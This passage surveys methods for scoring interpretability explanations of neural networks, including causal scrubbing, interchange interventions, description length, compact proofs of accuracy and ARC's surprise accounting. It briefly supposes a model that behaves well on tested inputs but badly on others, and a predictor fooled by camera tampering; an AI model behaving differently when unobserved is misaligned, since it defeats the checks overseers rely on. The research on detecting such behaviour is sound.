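The other study, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, examines induction, the continuation of repeated patterns. If "Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", a model can use induction to predict "ley". The study tests two heads that do this in a two-layer language model made only of attention heads and the token embeddings that feed them.

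An attention head compares a query from the current position with keys from earlier positions, then copies the values from the positions that match. In the standard account of induction, the query and the values come directly from the tokens, and the keys come from a first-layer head that records which token came just before. In the example, the query from the second "urs" matches the key at the position after the first "urs", so the head copies the "ley" there.

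The team tested the account on web text, at places where the last token was one that induction often helps with. The model's loss there was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the team replaced the two heads' outputs with their outputs on other texts. The percentages below are shares of this 0.053 increase. They are not comparable with the percentages for parentheses, where the team set the baseline by shuffling the whole network's outputs.

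| Hypothesis | Query | Keys | Values | All at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, through their average attention to nearby tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The query and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads run unscrubbed for the query and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
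| Three of those heads act, for the query, as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account scores much lower as a whole than any of its three parts does alone. In every row, the score for testing all three parts together is within two percentage points of the product of their separate scores. Testing each part only while the rest of the network runs normally would therefore have made the account look better than it is.

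The team preferred the last hypothesis, although it scored lower than the previous one, which had reached 91%. The earlier hypothesis left four heads untouched without explaining what they did. The last one described three of them. These heads attend to earlier copies of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token itself. This description was specific enough to permit more swaps, and the score fell by only five points.

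Even the final hypothesis is mostly about where information flows. Each node of the explanatory graph just passes its value along, and the test removes the connections that the hypothesis treats as unimportant. The 86% therefore supports a claim about which routes are important, but it provides less evidence about what the activations mean than the parentheses study did.

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author at Redwood Research, later wrote that the work's main contribution was its negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research a few months afterwards. He still thought causal scrubbing was the most reasonable measure of how much of a behavior someone had explained. He believed other researchers rarely used it partly because it made their explanations look bad, and that those explanations really were unimpressive. Another researcher replied that it had worked fairly well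 on toy models, including the modular addition network described earlier, whose published explanation held up under scrubbing.

### How an uninformative or false hypothesis can pass

A low score shows that a hypothesis is incomplete or wrong. A high score is harder to interpret, and the easiest way to get one is to claim very little. Suppose someone treats the parentheses network as a single node and claims only that it computes whether a sequence is balanced. The algorithm may then swap the output on one balanced sequence for the output on another, but this leaves the average loss unchanged. The researchers set this hypothesis's score as 100%. A hypothesis in which every node represents the entire input also passes, because it treats no two different inputs as equivalent and so leaves the algorithm nothing to swap. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges that a lookup table can pass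 too, and describes the method as a check on a given interpretation, not a guarantee that the interpretation describes a mechanism.

A related problem is that the test can't check the steps inside a node. *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* (2023) tried the method on small programs whose workings were already known. One of them takes two numbers from 1 to 9, computes their reciprocals, and checks whether the first reciprocal is smaller. The hypothesis "it checks whether the first number is larger" passed perfectly, because the two procedures always agree on these inputs. They can disagree on other inputs, such as 1 and −1, where the first number is larger but its reciprocal is not smaller.

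Shlegeris replied that the test can still detect some differences between procedures. A single node labeled "sorts the list" would fit both quicksort and mergesort, which are two methods of sorting a list. But if the hypothesis gives each step of quicksort its own node and the network uses mergesort, the swaps will damage the output. The experiments in *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* support his claim. One program added four digits from left to right, and the hypotheses covered all 24 orders in which the digits could be added. Exchanging the first two digits didn't change the scrubbed loss, but the loss rose with the number of intermediate sums a hypothesis got wrong.

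Causal scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data. In the vault example, "the diamond is in the vault" and "the camera shows a diamond" are true of exactly the same inputs if the data contain no tampering. Labeling a node with either one permits the same swaps and gives the same score, so the test can't show which the predictor represents.

Some false hypotheses pass because errors cancel. In another example from *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing*, a program adds up a list of numbers whose last entry is either +1 or −1, but its total is always 2 too high, so its average error is 2. The false hypothesis is that the last entry doesn't matter, so the algorithm replaces it at random. Half the time the replacement is the same and the error stays at 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces +1, which cancels the program's error. In the remaining quarter,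 +1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average is still 2, so the hypothesis scores 100%. With squared errors the average would have risen from 4 to 6, so whether the test catches the false hypothesis depends on the choice of loss.

Redwood Research had already described two ways a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass in a real network. One involves components that work against each other. Suppose a rule of thumb adds 3 points to the right answer, a component that restrains it subtracts 1, and an unrelated component adds 1, for a total of 3. A hypothesis that mentions only the rule of thumb leaves out the other two components, but if their values on random inputs average zero, the scrubbed total is also 3.

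The other involves noise. Suppose two sources of random error are each +1 or −1 and always have the same sign. Their sum is 2 or −2, so the average squared error is 4. If the algorithm samples them separately, they cancel half the time and the average squared error drops to 2. The scrubbed network then does better than the real one only because the hypothesis left out a correlation. Something like this happened with the parentheses. A more detailed hypothesis normally scores lower, but adding detail about how the depth head's inputs arise raised the score from 77% to 84%. The researchers didn't think the gain was justified.

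### The authors' replies

Redwood Research handles these cases by letting an adversary add to the hypothesis. The adversary may add anything the hypothesis omits, and chooses whatever changes the scrubbed behavior most. In the rule-of-thumb example, the adversary would add the restraining component, which would lower the scrubbed total from 3 to 2. Whoever proposed the hypothesis would then have to find the other component to bring the total back up. A hypothesis passes this test only if it already includes every mechanism that matters for the behavior.

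A stronger adversary could choose the swaps directly. In the example of the program that adds up a list, the adversary could always replace the last entry with +1. The error would be 2 when the entry was already +1 and 4 when it was −1, for an average of 3. Since shuffled answers have an average error of 6, the score would drop from 100% to 75%. An adversary who could only add claims to the hypothesis wouldn't catch this mistake, because the swaps would still be random, and the average error stays at 2 as long as the swaps leave +1 and −1 equally common.

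Another remedy is to look at the loss on individual inputs, as *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* recommends. The Redwood team had chosen to compare averages because part of what a network does on a given input may be noise, and an explanation that had to reproduce every output would have to explain the noise too. Shlegeris gave the example of someone who wants to know why a model does well on test data in order to predict whether it will do well elsewhere. Explaining noise that has no effect on average performance wouldn't help with that. An average is much less useful if the aim is to check whether the normal reason for a prediction applies to a particular input, as in the vault example.

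A hypothesis can pass the test by claiming little. The causal scrubbing paper therefore recommends preferring the more specific of two explanations, other things being equal, but it leaves "specific" undefined. In the induction study, the researchers accepted a drop from 91% to 86% in exchange for a description of three heads. Most people would probably make the same choice, but the method gives no rule for how many percentage points a given amount of detail is worth.

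The available data also limit causal scrubbing, because the algorithm can only swap activations between inputs that agree exactly on the relevant feature. A hypothesis about a name that appears at three particular places in a text may apply to only one text in the collection, which leaves nothing to swap. For a quantity that varies continuously, two inputs may never have exactly the same value. In the parentheses study, the team handled this by predicting the activation from the quantity and treating only the prediction error as irrelevant.

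### Interchange interventions and causal abstraction

Researchers at Stanford had been working on a related test since 2020. It is based on causal abstraction, the idea that a simple graph correctly explains a network if changes have matching effects in both. Changing an activation in the network and then translating the outcome into the graph's terms should give the same result as translating the change first and making it in the graph.

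To test this, researchers use interchange interventions. For example, the network that checks whether either of the first two numbers is above 3 answers no on the base input (2, 1, 7). If researchers replace A with its value on a source input, (8, 0, 4), the network's answer changes to yes. The same replacement in the explanation sets "the first number is above 3" to true, which also changes the explanation's answer to yes. The score is the share of such replacements after which the network and the explanation give the same answer.

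Causal scrubbing changes only the network and uses the explanation to decide which swaps should be harmless. Interchange interventions change both the network and the explanation, and they include swaps that should alter the output, so they can reject some explanations that scrubbing can't. Suppose someone claims that A, B and C each hold a copy of the entire input, and that D outputs yes if any copy has a number above 3 in one of the first two places. Under this claim, scrubbing has to take A, B and C from the same input, so D's output is still correct and the claim passes. An interchange intervention can instead use (1, 1, 1) as the base input and replace only A with its value from the source input (2, 6, 7). The real A only records that 2 is not above 3, so the network still outputs no. The explanation outputs yes, because its A now holds (2, 6, 7) and 6 is above 3.

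Interchange interventions also compare outputs one input at a time, so errors can't cancel. The program that gives totals 2 too high would fail at once, because the explanation that ignores the last entry never gives the same total as the program.

In another respect, scrubbing is the stricter test, so each test accepts some explanations that the other rejects. Suppose A feeds B and C, B feeds C and D, and C feeds D. Scrubbing can use a different input for each of the three routes from A to D. Interchange interventions on the ordinary graph can replace the values of B and C, but D then depends on at most two inputs. Scrubbing can therefore expose a dependence between routes that interchange interventions would leave intact.

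Both tests look only at the final output. Full causal abstraction also requires the intermediate values to match, so it can reject an explanation with made-up steps that never affect the result:

| False explanation | Causal scrubbing | Interchange interventions | Full causal abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C each hold the entire input | pass | fail | fail |
| The last entry doesn't matter, in the program with totals 2 too high | pass | fail | fail |
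| Made-up steps with no effect on the output | pass | pass | fail |

Checking the intermediate values requires a map from each activation to its supposed meaning. Researchers can train such a map, but if it is flexible enough, it can do the claimed computation itself. For example, suppose someone claims that the earlier network that computes "a and b" first checks whether a and b are equal, then answers 1 if they are and a is 1. This procedure gives the right answers, but the network adds a and b and subtracts 1, without ever comparing them.

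Now suppose the map relabels each pair (a, b) as "equal or not" together with the value of a. With (1, 0) as the base and (0, 0) as the source, replacing "not equal" with "equal" gives "equal, and a is 1", which translates back to (1, 1). The network outputs 1, as the claim predicts. The output matches the prediction for every choice of base and source, so the false claim scores 100%. A simpler map that takes the difference a − b from the source and keeps the sum a + b from the base would have exposed the error, because the new pair is (0.5, 0.5) and the network outputs 0 instead of 1.

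Restricting researchers to simple maps avoids this problem, but assumes that networks store concepts in a simple way. Causal scrubbing doesn't need such a map, though its freedom to redraw the network's graph can have a similar effect. The problem matters for the vault because a layer of the predictor could preserve enough detail about the footage and the planned actions to determine where the diamond is, even if the predictor never computes the location. A sufficiently flexible map could then find "the diamond is in the vault" in that layer by computing the location itself.

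## Description length: how short an account of the network can be

Description length supplies the rule that causal scrubbing lacks for weighing detail against accuracy. It measures an explanation and its errors in the same unit:

> description length = bits to state the explanation + bits to correct its errors

A two-part code describes a record of everything a network does by giving an explanation and then a list of corrections. A receiver who knows nothing about the network can then reproduce the record exactly. Under the minimum description length (MDL) principle, the best explanation is the one that makes the combined length of the two parts smallest. A detail therefore belongs in the explanation if it takes fewer bits to state than it saves in corrections.

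### What the code has to reproduce

The record could contain the network's outputs, its activations or its weights, and each requires the sender to describe different things. The tiny network that computes "a and b" has four possible inputs, so a table of its outputs takes 4 bits. A sender reproducing the activations must also describe the unit g, even though g never affects the output. A sender reproducing the weights must include the zero that disconnects g.

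Another network might compute "a and b" in a different way. Its outputs would have the same description length, but its activations and weights might take far more bits to describe.

### Addition modulo 113

The modular addition network described earlier comes from Nanda and colleagues, who used 113 in place of the twelve hours on a clock. The network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. It has 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible inputs. Each answer takes log2(113) ≈ 6.82 bits, so a table of all the answers takes about 87,000 bits and needs no corrections.

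The explanation in terms of waves is much shorter. As *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) summarizes it, the network represents each number by sines and cosines at five frequencies, numbered 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then scores each candidate answer c by summing cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five frequencies k. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the runner-up would score 0.998, but the runner-up differs from one frequency to another, so the sum separates the right answer more clearly.

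Frequencies k and 113 − k describe the same wave, which leaves 56 to choose from. There are about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them, so naming the five takes about 22 bits. The receiver also needs the general algorithm. Suppose this is a program of 60 characters at 8 bits each, or 480 bits. Suppose also that the explanation gets 1% of the network's answers wrong. Identifying which 128 answers are wrong then takes about 1,030 bits, and correcting them takes about 870 more.

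| Account of the answers | Statement | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 87,000 bits | 0 | 87,000 bits |
| Waves, with 1% errors | 502 bits | 1,900 bits | 2,400 bits |
| The program "(a+b)%113", if the network is always right | 72 bits | 0 | 72 bits |

The description in terms of waves is much shorter than the table. Adding a detail that halved the error rate would save about 890 bits in corrections, so the detail would be worth including if stating it took fewer bits than that.

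As with the twelve-hour clock, the shortest account of the final answers is ordinary addition, which the network doesn't use. Specifying the waves' frequencies adds 22 bits without improving the predictions of those answers. The frequencies become useful when the record also includes the network's score for every candidate answer, about 1.44 million numbers. Ordinary addition predicts only which score is highest, while the waves predict the approximate value of every score. If the waves saved one bit per score, they would save about 1.44 million bits, far more than it takes to describe them.

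### How much the description language already contains

The program "(a+b)%113" is only nine characters long because many programming languages have a symbol for taking remainders. In a language without one, the sender would have to define the operation. If the language contained the wave algorithm, the sender could leave out the 480 bits and send only the frequencies. If the language had a built-in command for running this network, a single bit might be enough.

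The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This length depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes the length by at most a constant, which depends on the languages but not on the data. This is because a program in one language also runs in the other if it comes with an interpreter, whose length is fixed.

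The theorem helps when the data can grow without limit. The table for addition modulo n grows faster than n², so in any general-purpose language, the rule is shorter than the table once n is large enough, however long the interpreter is.

The invariance theorem doesn't help much with one fixed network. Suppose an interpreter between two description languages takes 5,000 bits. One language might describe the network's waves in 300 bits and a rival mechanism in 400, while the other takes 500 bits for the waves and 350 for the rival. The theorem allows this reversal because each description's length changes by far less than 5,000 bits between languages. The theorem also concerns the shortest possible program, which no algorithm can find in general, whereas researchers have to compare the explanations they have.

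The theorem also applies only to general-purpose languages, while most codes for neural networks allow just one form of description, such as a sum of features. And it gives no reason to prefer a language that people understand. In the vault example, the shortest account of the same predictor could differ between a language with a short word for "diamond" and one that describes only atoms. A description length therefore means little unless the researcher states the language, preferably one chosen before seeing the results.

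### Proofs of a network's accuracy

Researchers can also measure how much computation an explanation saves, rather than how long its text is. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with a single attention head and no multilayer perceptron, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

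In these networks, the attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the one just below it (41 compared with 40, for example). It then copies whatever it attends to, so the network usually outputs the largest number. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

A proof consists of a program that computes a number from the weights, together with an argument that this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy. The argument is short, so the length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. The longest proof runs the network on all 16.8 million inputs, which gives the exact accuracy. The shortest requires no computation and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%.

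Most of the strategies in between are worst-case ablations. If a proof doesn't take some part of the network into account, it has to assume that this part does as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues built 102 strategies, including these:

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 1 billion |
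| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Also group small numbers together | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| The same, without separating averages | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |
| Grouping, with simplified attention scores | 4 million | 67.5% | 4,000 |

The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the other figures are rounded to powers of two. Unexplained dimensions are the free quantities someone would still have to measure to describe the network's behavior fully if the explanation is right.

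The 95.3% proof uses a property of this architecture to check only simpler sequences. For the sequence 5, 9, 2, 7, these keep 9 as the maximum and 7 at the end, and fill the remaining places with at most one other number from the original, such as 5, 9, 5, 7 or 2, 9, 2, 7. If the network is right on all of them, it is also right on the original. The number of cases therefore grows with the cube of 64 instead of its fourth power.

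Reducing the computation below cubic requires knowing how the attention head works. The head gives little attention to numbers well below the maximum, so the proof can assume each is as harmful as the worst of them. This saves a lot of computation but loosens the guarantee.

The difference between 34.9% and 70.2% comes from a better way of combining worst cases. Suppose two parts of a network add to the score of the right answer, and both depend on the largest number. For some largest numbers they contribute 10 and 0, and for others 0 and 10, so the total is always 10. Adding each part's separate worst case gives 0 + 0 = 0. Moving the second part's average for each largest number into the first part before taking the worst cases gives 10. The researchers knew where this would help because they knew which parts varied little in which respects.

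Across all the strategies, shorter proofs tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. The parts that Gross and colleagues could not shorten also seemed to be those they didn't understand, such as how the weights carry out the copying. They also learned about the network from some of the proofs. In one, they replaced part of the network's direct path from input to output with its average, and the guarantee hardly changed, which showed that the direct path doesn't depend much on the last number.

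The tightness of a guarantee depended on the accuracy of the explanation as well as the length of the proof. One simplification treats the attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of the number attended to. On average, this pattern was about 620 times as strong as the next one. Proofs of the same length tended to give tighter guarantees for networks in which the pattern was more dominant.

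Proof length and tightness have no common unit, so these results give a range of trade-offs rather than a single best explanation. ARC's surprise accounting measures two analogous quantities, both in bits. Unlike MDL, it counts an explanation's coincidences rather than the length of its text.

### Why proofs may not scale

ARC funded the work on compact proofs but considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, even if the interactions have nothing to do with the behavior. Each possible interaction adds an error term, and the proof has to assume the worst case for each one.

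The sum of 10,000 independent errors of +1 or −1 is typically around 100 in size, but in the worst case it is 10,000. Gross and colleagues ran into this gap even in their small transformers, where the table of attention scores is a product of several matrices. When they simplified each matrix separately and assumed the worst about how the errors combined, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became trivial. They could avoid this only by multiplying out the matrices, which is the computation the proof was supposed to avoid.

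More generally, it is hard to prove that something has no structure. ARC compares this to the Collatz conjecture, which says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and replace it with 3n + 1 when it is an odd number n. The usual informal argument for the conjecture treats the steps as random, but nobody has found a proof. Similarly, a large network might work well partly because millions of small errors are unrelated, even if there is no short proof that they are.

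ARC also produced a heuristic explanation of the same transformers. It roughly follows the 95.3% proof but estimates the error terms instead of assuming their worst-case values. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proven bounds were, but they are not guarantees. Gross and colleagues suggest a similar shift from worst-case to typical-case analysis as future work.

### Proofs for modular addition and group operations

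Proofs have since helped find gaps in published explanations. Researchers had described what goes into the multilayer perceptron of a modular addition network and what comes out, but they had checked the step in between by trying every input, so this part of the explanation was still a table. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) replaced the table with a formula for a family of networks that add modulo 59.

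They found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency, and that the shift in its output is almost exactly twice the shift in its input. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the neurons is like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles, one per neuron. The exact area is proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)), which is the score the network needs at frequency k.

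Yip and colleagues could then bound the error of the rectangles in time proportional to the number of weights, without running the multilayer perceptron on every pair of inputs. They found the same structure in another 150 trained networks.

A second follow-up studied networks that combine permutations. Five objects can be put in 120 orders, and the network must predict the result of one rearrangement followed by another. Two earlier papers had given different explanations of how networks do this. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a third that accounts for findings from both.

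They also wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation as input and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The program builds an idealized network from the explanation, works out how clearly it favors the right answer, and checks whether the real network is close enough to give the same answer. A false explanation can make the bound looser but can't raise it above the network's true accuracy, because the program doesn't assume the explanation is true.

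The program ran three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues couldn't get a useful bound from the earlier explanations alone. The speedup is modest compared with the one for the transformers that find the largest number, but here there are only 14,400 pairs of permutations to try.

### Choosing feature dictionaries by description length

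In the modular addition example, the code had to reproduce a network's outputs. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the same idea to activations. They treat a sparse autoencoder's features as a code for the activations on each token, which takes roughly this many bits:

> bits per token ≈ active features × (bits per value + log2(dictionary size))

One autoencoder for GPT-2 has 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a typical token. Identifying each active feature takes about 14.6 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 25,000, and giving its value takes another 7, for a total of about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations with the same precision would take 5,376 bits.

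At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature would be active at a time, which is as sparse as possible, but identifying it would take 1,999 bits. The formula gives a total of 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993, which is 7 × 1,999, so they seem to have multiplied two numbers that their formula adds. The ordinary autoencoder's code is still the shortest if the total is 2,006 bits, but by a much smaller margin.

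These figures leave out the dictionary itself, because the sender transmits it only once. At 7 bits per number, the GPT-2 dictionary would take about 134 million bits. It saves nearly 4,000 bits per token compared with the raw activations, so the savings exceed its size after about 34,000 tokens. The dictionary of all possible texts would never save as many bits as it takes to send. The figures also leave out the bits needed to correct the autoencoder's errors, which favors the autoencoder because its features capture only 93% of the variance in the activations.

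In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared only dictionaries with the same reconstruction error. Narrow dictionaries with many active features learned small spots and fragments. Very wide ones learned nearly whole digits, much like memorized examples. Choosing the sparsest dictionary would have selected one of these, but the shortest code came from a dictionary in between, whose features looked like pen strokes that could appear in several digits.

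The two criteria also differ on when to split features. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder can learn just these two, or three that never occur together: "only A", "only B" and "both".

| How often A and B occur together | Two features | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (as if by chance) | 0.94 bits per input | 0.95 bits per input |
| 8% of inputs | 0.94 bits per input | 0.69 bits per input |

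The three-feature version is sparser in both cases, because an input with both A and B activates one feature instead of two. But its code is shorter only when A and B occur together often enough to justify a separate feature for the pair.

The code can also use the fact that some features imply others. If half of all inputs mention an animal and half of those mention a bird, encoding separate features for "bird" and "other animal" takes 1.62 bits per input. Sending "animal" first, and "bird or not" only when there is an animal, takes 1.5 bits. The second code is less sparse, because an input that mentions a bird activates two features instead of one.

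The shortest possible code might be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues require that people can understand each feature, or each small family of related features, without knowing which others are active. This rules out decoders that combine features in arbitrary ways, even if they would save bits. They measure description length only for codes that meet this condition.

### Breaking the weights into components

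A dictionary of features describes the results of a network's calculations but not the weights that produce them. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, instead break the weights themselves into components that add up to the original network. On any given input, most of the components should be unnecessary. The description lists the ones the network needs:

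> bits per input = the sum, over the components in use, of (log2(number of components) + α × rank)

A component's rank measures how complicated it is. A rank-one component reads a single pattern and writes a single pattern. The number α determines how much each unit of rank adds to the description length, and researchers set it by hand.

The value of α determines how finely the method divides the network. Suppose there are 1,024 components, so naming one takes 10 bits, and two rank-one components are used equally often and sometimes together. If α is 5, merging them shortens the description when more than half the uses of each coincide with a use of the other. If α is 45, more than 90% must coincide. At α = 0, everything merges into a single component, which is the original network. The number of mechanisms the method finds therefore depends partly on the α chosen in advance.

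Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks with known mechanisms and recovered those mechanisms with small errors. In one network, some mechanisms were spread over several layers. The method required too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings to use on larger networks.

A short description of this kind can still amount to a lookup table. Someone could invent a separate component for every training input, each giving the right output on that input, and then add one last component so that they all sum to the original weights. Every input would need only one component, but the components would have nothing to do with how the network works.

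Researchers exclude such cases by requiring that unused components can be removed in any combination, fully or partly, without changing the output. A later method checked random combinations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) found that random checks were not enough, because an adversary could still find combinations that made the output worse than random guessing. Its method uses an adversary to search for damaging combinations throughout training.

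They applied it to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The result has about 10,000 rank-one components in use, of which an average token needs 205. They then ran the model with different sets of components and compared its loss with the loss at earlier points in its training:

| Components that run | Loss | Share of training compute that reaches the same loss |
|---|---|---|
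| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed components, with the others weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Every component with any estimated importance | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 8% to 27% is similar to the 10% for GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, although this method replaces the weight matrices in all four layers, not just the activations of one layer. The comparison is rough because the two models are so different.

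The adversary can still do serious damage by searching for a harmful combination of ablations. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want to improve on this but don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. Unused components each add a little noise, which normally cancels out, but an adversary can remove all the negative noise and keep the positive. The researchers haven't settled how much robustness is enough, and suggest considering which ablations people would want to make.

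The components can be used to change the model as well as describe it. Altering a single component by hand changed how the model predicts emoticons. This is evidence that the component is part of the mechanism behind those predictions, though the edit is so far only a proof of concept.

Bushnaq and colleagues also point out that the length of a list of weights is only a proxy for the length of an account of the calculation, because a few simple components can interact in complicated ways when their outputs pass through the network's nonlinear steps. The formula does not count this complexity, and the researchers know of no general way to measure how simple a component's part in the calculation is.

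## Surprise accounting: how much remains unexplained, in bits

Surprise accounting is ARC's method for scoring heuristic explanations, and lower scores are better. The score depends on coincidences rather than length, so a single coincidental fact about the network can add several bits even when a page of algebra adds none.

### Best guesses that can change

ARC calls heuristic explanations, like the earlier estimate for the digits of π, defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn them. Unlike extrapolations from a sample, they assume no structure beyond what someone has pointed out. ARC illustrates the difference by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to 2^30 (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. The number 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, for example, has three, which is odd. If nobody has pointed out any structure, the best guess is 50%. Suppose someone checks 100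 of these numbers at random and finds that 60 have an even number of prime factors. Extrapolating from the sample would give 60%. The heuristic estimate stays almost exactly at 50%, because it replaces the guess with the facts only for the 100 numbers checked and assumes they reveal nothing about the rest.

ARC wants estimates of this kind for neural networks because a model that behaves well on every test input might still behave badly on others. The estimates should follow from the weights, without assuming that untested inputs resemble tested ones. ARC expects that if an estimate is badly wrong, the network contains some structure that would explain the error and could be used to correct the estimate.

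### Two sources of surprise

Suppose 200 of the first 1,000 digits of π were zeros (in fact, about a tenth are). If the digits were random, getting at least this many zeros would be a surprise of nearly 70 bits. Now suppose someone finds a rule that predicts 200 zeros, but it is one of 1,024 rules that seemed equally plausible beforehand. The fact that this particular rule fits is a surprise of 10 bits. Given the rule, getting at least 200 zeros is no more surprising than a coin landing heads, which adds 1 bit and brings the total to 11.

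ARC's formula adds these two amounts:

> total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation depends on how many things had to be true of the network for the explanation to apply, and how unlikely each was. The surprise given the explanation is how unlikely the behavior still seems to someone who knows the explanation. Statisticians use a similar sum, the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes a model for its adjustable parameters and for fitting the data badly.

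A step that follows logically from earlier ones adds no surprise. Neither does checking something that the explanation already predicts.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

In 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC worked through the example of a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with 8 inputs. The circuit has a top and a bottom half, and each receives all 8 inputs. In each half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two more gates combine the results, and one last gate produces the half's output. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. Any connection into a gate may carry a NOT. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE for every combination of inputs.

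| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 bit | 106.25 bits | 107.25 bits |
| Also the pattern of NOTs | 16 bits | 91.17 bits | 107.17 bits |
| Also the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

The circuit has 2^8 = 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, we'd expect TRUE or FALSE with equal probability for each, so 256 TRUEs are as surprising as 256 heads in a row, which is 256 bits of surprise. Running the circuit on every input wouldn't reduce the total, because the results would become part of the explanation and each would still be a 1-bit surprise.

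**The final OR.** An OR gate outputs TRUE unless both its inputs are FALSE, so it outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs. The final gate could just as easily have been an AND, so the fact that it is an OR adds 1 bit of surprise. Knowing this reduces the surprise of each TRUE from 1 bit to log2(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, for a total of 106.25 bits across all 256.

Each connection in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. There are 15 of these pairs, including the two connections into the final gate. In the 8 pairs that come straight from the inputs, exactly one of the two connections has a NOT. In the other 7, either both have one or neither does. Each pair could have been of the other kind, so this pattern of NOTs takes 15 bits to specify.

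This pattern makes the outputs of the two halves differ more often than they would by chance. The first gates in the top half receive the opposite of what their counterparts in the bottom half receive, a correlation of −1. A gate and its counterpart then give opposite outputs if they are of different kinds, but if they are both ANDs or both ORs, their outputs differ half the time on average, as unrelated outputs would. Nobody has yet noticed a pattern in the kinds of gates, so the explanation treats them as random, and the correlation weakens to −0.5. It halves at each later layer, reaching −0.125 at the final OR.

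The chance that both inputs to the final OR are FALSE therefore drops from 25% to about 22%. This reduces the surprise of the 256 outputs by 15.08 bits, barely more than the 15 bits that the pattern adds to the explanation.

Wherever one half of the circuit has an AND, the other has an OR. There are seven such pairs, so this pattern adds another 7 bits. By De Morgan's laws, "not (a and b)" means the same as "(not a) or (not b)". Together with the pattern of NOTs, this makes the bottom half the exact negation of the top half. One half is therefore always TRUE, which makes the final OR TRUE. De Morgan's laws add no surprise because they hold for every circuit.

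### Finding a better explanation

Hilton had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, copying and negating it to make the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR. He concluded that it had no further structure to exploit, unless some arose by chance.

A weaker claim about the gates would lower the total. For example, "(a or b) or ((not a) or (not b))" is always TRUE, even though both halves use an OR gate. In each of the seven pairs of gates, only one of the four combinations can keep the output from always being TRUE, either two ANDs or two ORs depending on the NOTs that follow. Two random gates avoid that combination three quarters of the time, so checking that they do takes 0.415 bits per pair instead of 1. The total drops to about 18.9 bits, and the explanation still guarantees that the output is always TRUE. Hilton's version uses more bits because it includes details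 that the behavior doesn't depend on.

ARC hoped to automate the search for explanations. In the circuit, the explanation's adjustable settings are the labels "same" and "different" on the pairs of connections. For a real network, a computer could adjust similar settings step by step to minimize total surprise while the network is being trained.

The circuit shows one difficulty with such a search. Suppose someone notices the pattern of ANDs and ORs before the pattern of NOTs. If the NOTs are random, the two halves are unrelated at the final gate, so the pattern of ANDs and ORs explains nothing by itself. Including it in the explanation would raise the total from 107.25 bits to 114.25. A search that accepted only immediate improvements would therefore reject it, although it is needed to reach 23 bits.

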